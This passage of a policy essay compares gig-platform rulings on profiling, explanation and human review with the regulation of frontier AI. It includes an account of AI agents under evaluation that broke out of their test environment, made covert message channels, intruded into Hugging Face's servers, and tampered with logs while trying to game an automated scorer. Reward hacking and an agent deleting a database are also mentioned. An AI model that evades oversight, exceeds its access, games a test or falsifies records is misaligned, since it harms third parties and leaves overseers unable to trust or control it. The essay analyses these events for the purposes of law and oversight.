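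On 18 March 2026 the Rome court annulled the decision. Following a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, it held that a pending case must move to the new lead authority if no final decision has been made. It rejected the Garante's distinction because a court would have to examine how long each violation lasted, which is part of the merits, before deciding which authority was competent. The distinction could also split one investigation between several authorities.

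The Rome court did cite a rider case, in which Italy's Court of Cassation had upheld the Garante's competence over Foodinho. The official summary of that ruling, *Ordinanza n. 27189* (2023), shows that the decision depended partly on whether the Italian company decided for itself how to handle riders' data. The Rome court used the precedent against the Garante because OpenAI had no Italian company that made such decisions. This is the clearest documented use of a platform ruling in a case about a general-purpose model, and it concerns only which regulator may act.

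The court did not reach OpenAI's other arguments. According to the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, cited in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The decision therefore offers little guidance on training models with personal data. The outcome also shows that the rider cases are an awkward precedent for enforcement, because the Garante could use the exception for local matters against Foodinho, but a chatbot available across the EU will seldom affect people in only one country.

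Data protection authorities have since turned to AI agents. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office published a report on them in January 2026, and the Spanish authority, the AEPD, issued guidance the following month. Both deal with questions such as who the controller is and when an agent makes automated decisions about people. The GDPR raises those questions with or without the rider cases, so their appearance in both documents is weak evidence that the cases had an influence. The Dutch authority, the AP, has a closer connection to the platform cases. It drafted its guidance on human review in March 2025, while its own case against Uber was still under way, and that guidance would apply to a company that uses agents to make decisions about people. The Uber investigation probably influenced the guidance, though through the regulator's experience rather than a court's precedent.

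### China's riders and the algorithm registry

In China the evidence that delivery riders changed the law is much stronger, and courts had little to do with it. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", an investigation into how the two dominant companies, Meituan and Ele.me, set delivery times so short that riders ran red lights and rode against traffic to avoid fines. Sheehan and Du (2022) report in *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* that some recommended routes went straight through walls. The *Renwu* article drew on years of fieldwork by Chinese sociologists and caused widespread anger. Ele.me responded by letting customers choose to wait five more minutes, which many people saw as shifting the problem onto customers.

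In July 2021 seven Chinese government bodies told platforms to stop using the "strictest algorithm" to set riders' targets and to use a "moderate" one. A month later the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content, published draft rules on recommendation algorithms. Article 20 of the final rules, in force since March 2022, requires companies that dispatch work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest and to improve how the algorithms assign orders and set pay and schedules.

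Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) reports that advisers who took part in the drafting attributed the provisions on workers to the *Renwu* article and the public reaction to it. The advisers are anonymous, but the sequence of events supports their account, as does the lack of any obvious connection between Article 20 and the regulator's usual concern with online content. No comparable testimony links a European platform ruling to a provision of the AI Act.

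The riders had little say. Police detained people who led strikes, while the government regulated the conditions they were striking about. The companies did respond to the rules. Meituan stated in its filing with the regulator that it calculates four delivery times and gives riders the longest. Sheehan cautions that riders' conditions reportedly remained gruelling.

The 2022 rules also created the algorithm registry that Chinese regulators now use for chatbots, but the registry has a separate origin from the rules' provisions on platform work. The rules as a whole grew out of the Communist Party's alarm at Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm chose stories according to readers' interests instead of the party's priorities. Sheehan traces the registry to China's long practice of making companies file details of websites and other projects. One legal scholar had called for a registry of algorithms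 in 2016, after a student died following a bogus treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. During the drafting, an expert also pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use.

A company must register an algorithm if it can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The filing includes the training data and a security self-assessment, and the regulator keeps most of it confidential. In November 2022 the government extended the system to companies that supply technology for synthetic media. The generative AI measures of July 2023 required providers of chatbots that could influence public opinion to file under the existing rules. Regulators began accepting filings only once they were satisfied with a model, which made registration close to licensing. According to Sheehan, a draft standard of October 2023 would have required acceptable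 answers to more than 90% of sensitive prompts.

China has the best-documented case of riders changing a national law on algorithms, but the 2023 measures for general-purpose models have no equivalent of Article 20. They reused the registry, which was meant for controlling content. Chatbot providers must file their models because the models can influence opinion, and this requirement does not depend on the Meituan riders' case.

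### Grading the influence

These grades measure how much the platform cases shaped the law that now applies to general-purpose models and systems built on them. "Strong" means there is a documented link between the cases and the substance of a rule. "Moderate" means the cases changed how people apply or argue about a rule whose text is older or came from elsewhere. "Weak" means the link is indirect or the cases served as an example.

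Explanation is the hardest concept to grade. The drivers' cases gave critics of the AI Act their best example of a right that the proposal lacked, and Parliament then added such a right. The grade would be higher if a member of Parliament or an official had said that the cases were the reason. Without such evidence, the older texts and the campaign by civil society organisations explain Article 86 at least as well.

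| Concept or rule | Main source | Contribution of the platform cases | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiling | GDPR definition, which the AI Act adopts | Findings on rider scores that help to apply it | Moderate |
| Automated decision | French law of 1978, the 1995 directive, credit-scoring judgments | Treated ratings, ride assignment and deactivation as decisions | Moderate |
| Explanation | The 1978 and 1995 texts; Parliament's amendments | Required factors and weights; served as an argument for Article 86 | Moderate |
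| Human review | The 1995 directive and the 2018 guidelines | Made companies prove that a person had intervened | Moderate |
| Human oversight | Ethics guidelines of 2019 and product safety law | No documented contribution | None |
| High-risk status of worker management | White Paper of February 2020 | Indirect link to the mention of platform workers in the preamble | Weak |
| Information for workers' representatives | EU directive of 2002 | The Riders' Law as an example in the debate | Weak |
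| Division of duties between provider and deployer | Product safety law | No documented contribution | None |
| Articles 53 and 55, Code of Practice | Product safety law, needs of companies building on models, laboratory practice | No documented contribution | None |
| China's Article 20 on dispatched work | Public anger over riders' deadlines | Strong influence from riders' conditions, though not from court cases | None on the 2023 measures |
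| China's algorithm registry | Content control and earlier filing systems | Platforms were among the companies that filed | None |

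## Whether the borrowed concepts distort the governance of general-purpose AI

The platform cases made no documented contribution to the AI Act's duties for model providers, but the concepts of profiling, explanation and human review still shape how many lawyers and regulators approach AI. A critic could argue that this is harmful because it leads people to look for someone with a grievance about a decision, when the worst damage from a powerful model may involve no decision about anyone. The criticism has three premises, and a person can accept one without accepting the others.

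One premise of the borrowed concepts is that they apply to decisions about identifiable people. PPC Land's article on the Uber fine explains that Article 22 depends on whether a system's output has consequences for a person, not on whether the system is called AI. Suspending an account counts, while choosing which advertisement someone sees generally does not. Baum and Laux add that European lawyers often equate human oversight with having a person involved in each decision, which is how many of them read Article 22.

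The second premise is that much of the risk from general-purpose models is of another kind. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* lists the four systemic risks in the European Commission's guidance: biological attacks, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. The July 2026 text of a U.S. House bill, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), also focuses on large-scale harm, defining catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Unlike a suspended rider, someone killed in such an incident was not evaluated by software, so a right to an explanation would be useless to the victim's family.

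The last premise, that effort spent on notices and reviewers comes at the expense of testing, security and incident reporting, is the hardest to attribute. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful AI, told The Next Web that companies should take "preventive action, not merely corrective action", but he was talking about AI laboratories, not criticising the GDPR. The article on the flaws of human oversight policies comes closer, because it argues that formal checking makes faulty systems look acceptable. The worry is more pressing because the unit in the EU's AI Office that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people in summer 2026.

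If all three premises hold, rules modelled on riders' rights misdirect the governance of general-purpose AI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, on a set of cybersecurity exercises called ExploitGym. The test environment was supposed to be isolated. Some exercises were so hard that their creators suspected they were impossible. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents turned a file-sharing system into a message board, got onto the internet and broke into other companies' systems. Their main target was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

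OpenAI asked METR and the research group Redwood Research to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Early reports said the agents were trying to steal the answers, but the investigators concluded that the agents could already produce answers without solving the exercises properly.

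Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI staff could have acted earlier. In May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

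The agents had not evaluated or decided anything about a person. An incident monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, lists the affected party as "business" and the harm as economic and reputational in OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), though an AI system wrote that entry. Most duties familiar from the platform cases would therefore not have applied:

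| Duty | Would it have applied? | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and explanation of automated decisions | No | No |
| Human review on request | No | No, because Hugging Face learned of the attack only once it was under way |
| Impact assessment under the GDPR | Only if the planned test had been likely to put people's rights at high risk | Perhaps, if it had asked what the agents could reach |
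| Security and breach notification under the GDPR | Yes, if the agents reached personal data | A little, but Hugging Face would have had to notify as well, although it was the victim |
| Protection for staff who overrule software (Platform Work Directive) | No, it covers platforms | Possibly, for an employee who wanted to stop a costly test |
| Detailed proof from the company that holds the records (Amsterdam, 2023) | Not in this form | Yes, in any dispute afterwards |

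The decision of 27 June casts doubt on human review as a safeguard. An employee looked at an alert, could apparently have stopped the evaluation, and chose not to. This was more human involvement than Uber could show for three of the four drivers, but it prevented nothing. The alert may have looked minor without the observations from May. If so, a second reviewer would not have helped much, but requiring staff to record and share such observations might have. A reviewer also could not have corrected a problem in training. OpenAI found that some models had earned rewards after exploiting weaknesses in their environment, which can reinforce the behaviour.

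So the incident supports the critic's first two premises, but the rules made for frontier models did not fit it well either. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that this duty applies only once a model is on the market, and OpenAI had never released the research model that did most of the damage. (GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, was a public product by late August.) "Placing on the market" comes from product safety law, which covers goods such as toys and medical devices, so the misfit here did not come from the law on riders.

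The wiki in that article's title was a dormant German-language site where other OpenAI agents had passed messages for two months, in about 18,000 posts. The EU's Code of Practice gives providers five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Nobody had shown that the agents on the wiki caused measurable harm, so it was unclear whether either deadline applied. OpenAI filed a report, but the Commission would not say when.

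SB 53, California's law on frontier models, has been in force since January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, state laws of this kind treat a model's use of deceptive techniques to evade its developer's controls as a critical safety incident. Yet the state's suit against OpenAI relies on older and more general law, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The state alleges a public nuisance and claims that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. It wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from its risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office reports in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*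 that fifteen states have also demanded transparency from the company.

### Four replies

Deployed models do make decisions about people. The recruiter who ranks 200 applications and the insurer whose agent refuses claims use general-purpose models, and their applicants and customers need the same protections the drivers needed. Article 22 is also applied more often than its reputation suggests. PPC Land mentions a Berlin court that in August 2026 upheld an order against a solar company for running automated credit checks before it visited customers' sites. A language model with access to the right records could do the same check, and the law would treat it the same way. This reply does not refute the critic's second premise, but it means that a regulator who dropped the borrowed concepts would leave people whom general-purpose models already affect without protection.

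The two kinds of duty can also coexist. The Dutch officials who fined Uber would not otherwise have been testing models for biological risks, and the AI Office does not handle riders' complaints. Abolishing notices would not add anyone to its 36 evaluators. The duties more plausibly compete for attention inside a company. In the insurer example, checking every action took 56 reviewers, while checking only refusals took nine. An insurer that read "human review" as a person checking every action would pay 47 extra salaries for dull and mostly useless work, and that money could have funded a lot of testing. The critic is right to object to that reading, but the Uber judgments don't require it.

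Individual rights also produced evidence that regulators lacked. The French drivers' complaint to the CNIL led to three fines against Uber, totaling about €1.125 billion. No authority had found the problem through its own inspections. With frontier AI, too, people outside the company have so far been the first to notice problems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew whose agents were behind it, and outside researchers found the wiki. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained about the intrusion: "We learned of it from a corporate blog."

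A reporting duty that depends on the provider noticing first is weak for the same reason. An access request would not solve this, because a company that has been attacked has no general right to the attacker's logs, but the idea behind such requests applies well here. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. METR had part of that access in this case, with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. But OpenAI had asked it to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the missed warnings of May and June fell outside its task. Uber's explanations to its drivers had the same flaw, because the company under scrutiny chose what to explain.

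The last reply concerns collective rights, the least used of the borrowed concepts. An explanation given to one person cannot show that an agent refuses 18% of valid claims, but a works council or union entitled to request test results could find out. Under employment law, a court can even stop a system before it is widely used, as the Nanterre court did with a company's AI pilot. The possible victims of a cyberattack, however, have no elected council to represent them. State attorneys general and consumer associations can act for them, but only after an attack and with whatever records they can obtain.

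Together, the replies weaken the claim about attention the most. A narrower version still holds. The borrowed concepts mislead when a company or legislator uses them as a substitute for engineering, for example by putting an approval button on an agent that has access to too many systems.

### When frontier rules crowd out ordinary ones

Concern about frontier models can also draw attention away from software that manages workers. The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but the duties for worker-management software start on 2 December 2027. For those 16 months, the EU can fine a laboratory under the Act for failing to assess the risk of a cyberattack, but it cannot use the Act's high-risk rules against the vendor of a system that scores riders. The GDPR still covers the riders. Concern about frontier models did not necessarily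 cause the delay. The Next Web describes it as part of a deal to thin out the Act, which suggests pressure for deregulation.

Definitions can also exclude workers. In the example of a weekend's suspension, a driver lost €504. It would take about two million such suspensions to reach the $1 billion threshold in the July text of the FRONTIER Act, and even then they would not be a single incident, and lost earnings would not be property damage. A bill on catastrophes can't be expected to protect drivers, but a legislature that passes one could consider AI dealt with and go no further.

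Preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws, would make that danger concrete. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed up to July 2026, but judges it harmful on balance as written because it would override state AI laws. If those included rules on hiring software, such as the ones in Illinois, job applicants would lose protection in exchange for rules on bioweapons and cyberattacks.

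Other evidence suggests that legislators and officials can attend to both. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ordinary ChatGPT users, including children, before California sued over the break-in. None of the three main federal bills of late 2026 would override stronger state laws. Europe's record is less reassuring, since only four countries met the deadline for the Platform Work Directive.

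### How long enforcement takes

The August 2026 fine against Uber was for conduct from 2018 to 2022, and Uber has appealed. A developer that replaced its main model every six months would do so twelve times in the six years between the drivers' complaint and the fine. By then it may be impossible to run the model that caused the harm.

Courts may overturn the fine. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR had been annulled by courts or was being challenged by companies. The contested fines include all three from the drivers' complaint. Fines are also rare in the Netherlands, where the authority imposed them in 0.03% of cases between 2018 and 2023.

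But enforcement is not equally slow for every tool:

| Event | Response | Time between them | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers complain about Uber, 2020 | Dutch fine, August 2026 | About six years | Uber has appealed |
| ChatGPT shows some users the titles of others' chats, 20 March 2023 | Italy's temporary ban, 30 March 2023 | 10 days | OpenAI agreed to take measures; a court annulled the later fine |
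| OpenAI admits its agents' role in the break-in, 21 July 2026 | California's lawsuit, 16 November 2026 | 118 days | Case pending |

The Garante used the same regulation as the Dutch authority and acted within ten days, because a temporary order requires much less proof than a fine. The Amsterdam court's 2021 default judgment was also quick on paper, with a one-week deadline. So the delays come mainly from fines and the appeals that follow, and a frontier regime that relied on fines would probably be slow too. The Commission can fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and they will have as much reason as Uber to appeal.

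Comparing fines with the pace of models also slightly understates what fines can do. The Dutch authority punished a practice, suspending people without a human decision, that could have continued through any number of software updates. Poor monitoring of agents during tests is also a practice, and the prospect of a fine in 2032 for monitoring in 2026 could still influence how laboratories behave in the meantime, though it could not have stopped the agents in July.

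### Checks before release

Most of the tools of the platform era, apart from impact assessments and consultation, work after the harm. The American proposals of 2026 try to act earlier. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's admission. According to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. This requirement would not have helped much in July, because OpenAI's staff could apparently stop the evaluation in June but saw no need to, and the company did not know about the attack when it peaked.

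Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three more comprehensive proposals. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how they would do it:

| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
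| Standard | Binding standards set by the government | Government approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican | A Democrat | A Democrat |

A licence requirement for releasing models would have applied too late to protect Hugging Face, because the agents escaped during the kind of test on which such a licence would depend. The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier, with evaluators testing models before a company uses them internally as well as before release. But the accident happened during an evaluation, so the regulator would also need rules on how laboratories isolate and monitor the models they test. The bill's sponsors seem to have had this in mind. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while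 their models break out of test environments.

The July incident also shows why a good test score should not be enough to pass the gate. The agents spent most of their effort getting the scorer to accept answers they had not earned, and tampered with the logs of their actions. An examiner who saw only the scores and those logs would have been in much the same position as a driver given only Uber's own account of its fraud rules.

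Checks before release also require enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a proposal for such checks, warns that the requirement will work only to the extent that the testing agency can keep pace with new models. It suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government testers could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch. If each laboratory released four models a year, a unit the size of the AI Office's would have 36 ÷ 20 = 1.8 working years for each release if it did nothing else. That might be enough for a routine check but probably not for a serious search for hidden behaviour.

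The three bills are not law. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would start only 18 months after it passed, a delay Hashim calls the bill's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could, however, issue emergency orders to stop a model almost immediately. The bill would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Such a rule could have helped Hugging Face and the baker whose order database an agent deleted, since neither had a decision to contest.

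Testing before release cannot replace the riders' rights. A model could pass every test for cyberattacks and bioweapons and still give a driver in Zaragoza a D because of one curt message to a dispatcher. Examiners in Washington or Brussels would not know about that message, but the driver could find it if he had an explanation and a manager willing to look at the file.

The new proposals also rely on the old concepts. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government could require companies that develop frontier models to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and his colleagues read as a power to forbid fully automated AI research. Regulators would then have to decide whether a researcher who approves an agent's experiments is really overseeing them. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal faced a similar question about the risk team in Krakow, and its demand for evidence that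 a person had really intervened would be a good starting point.
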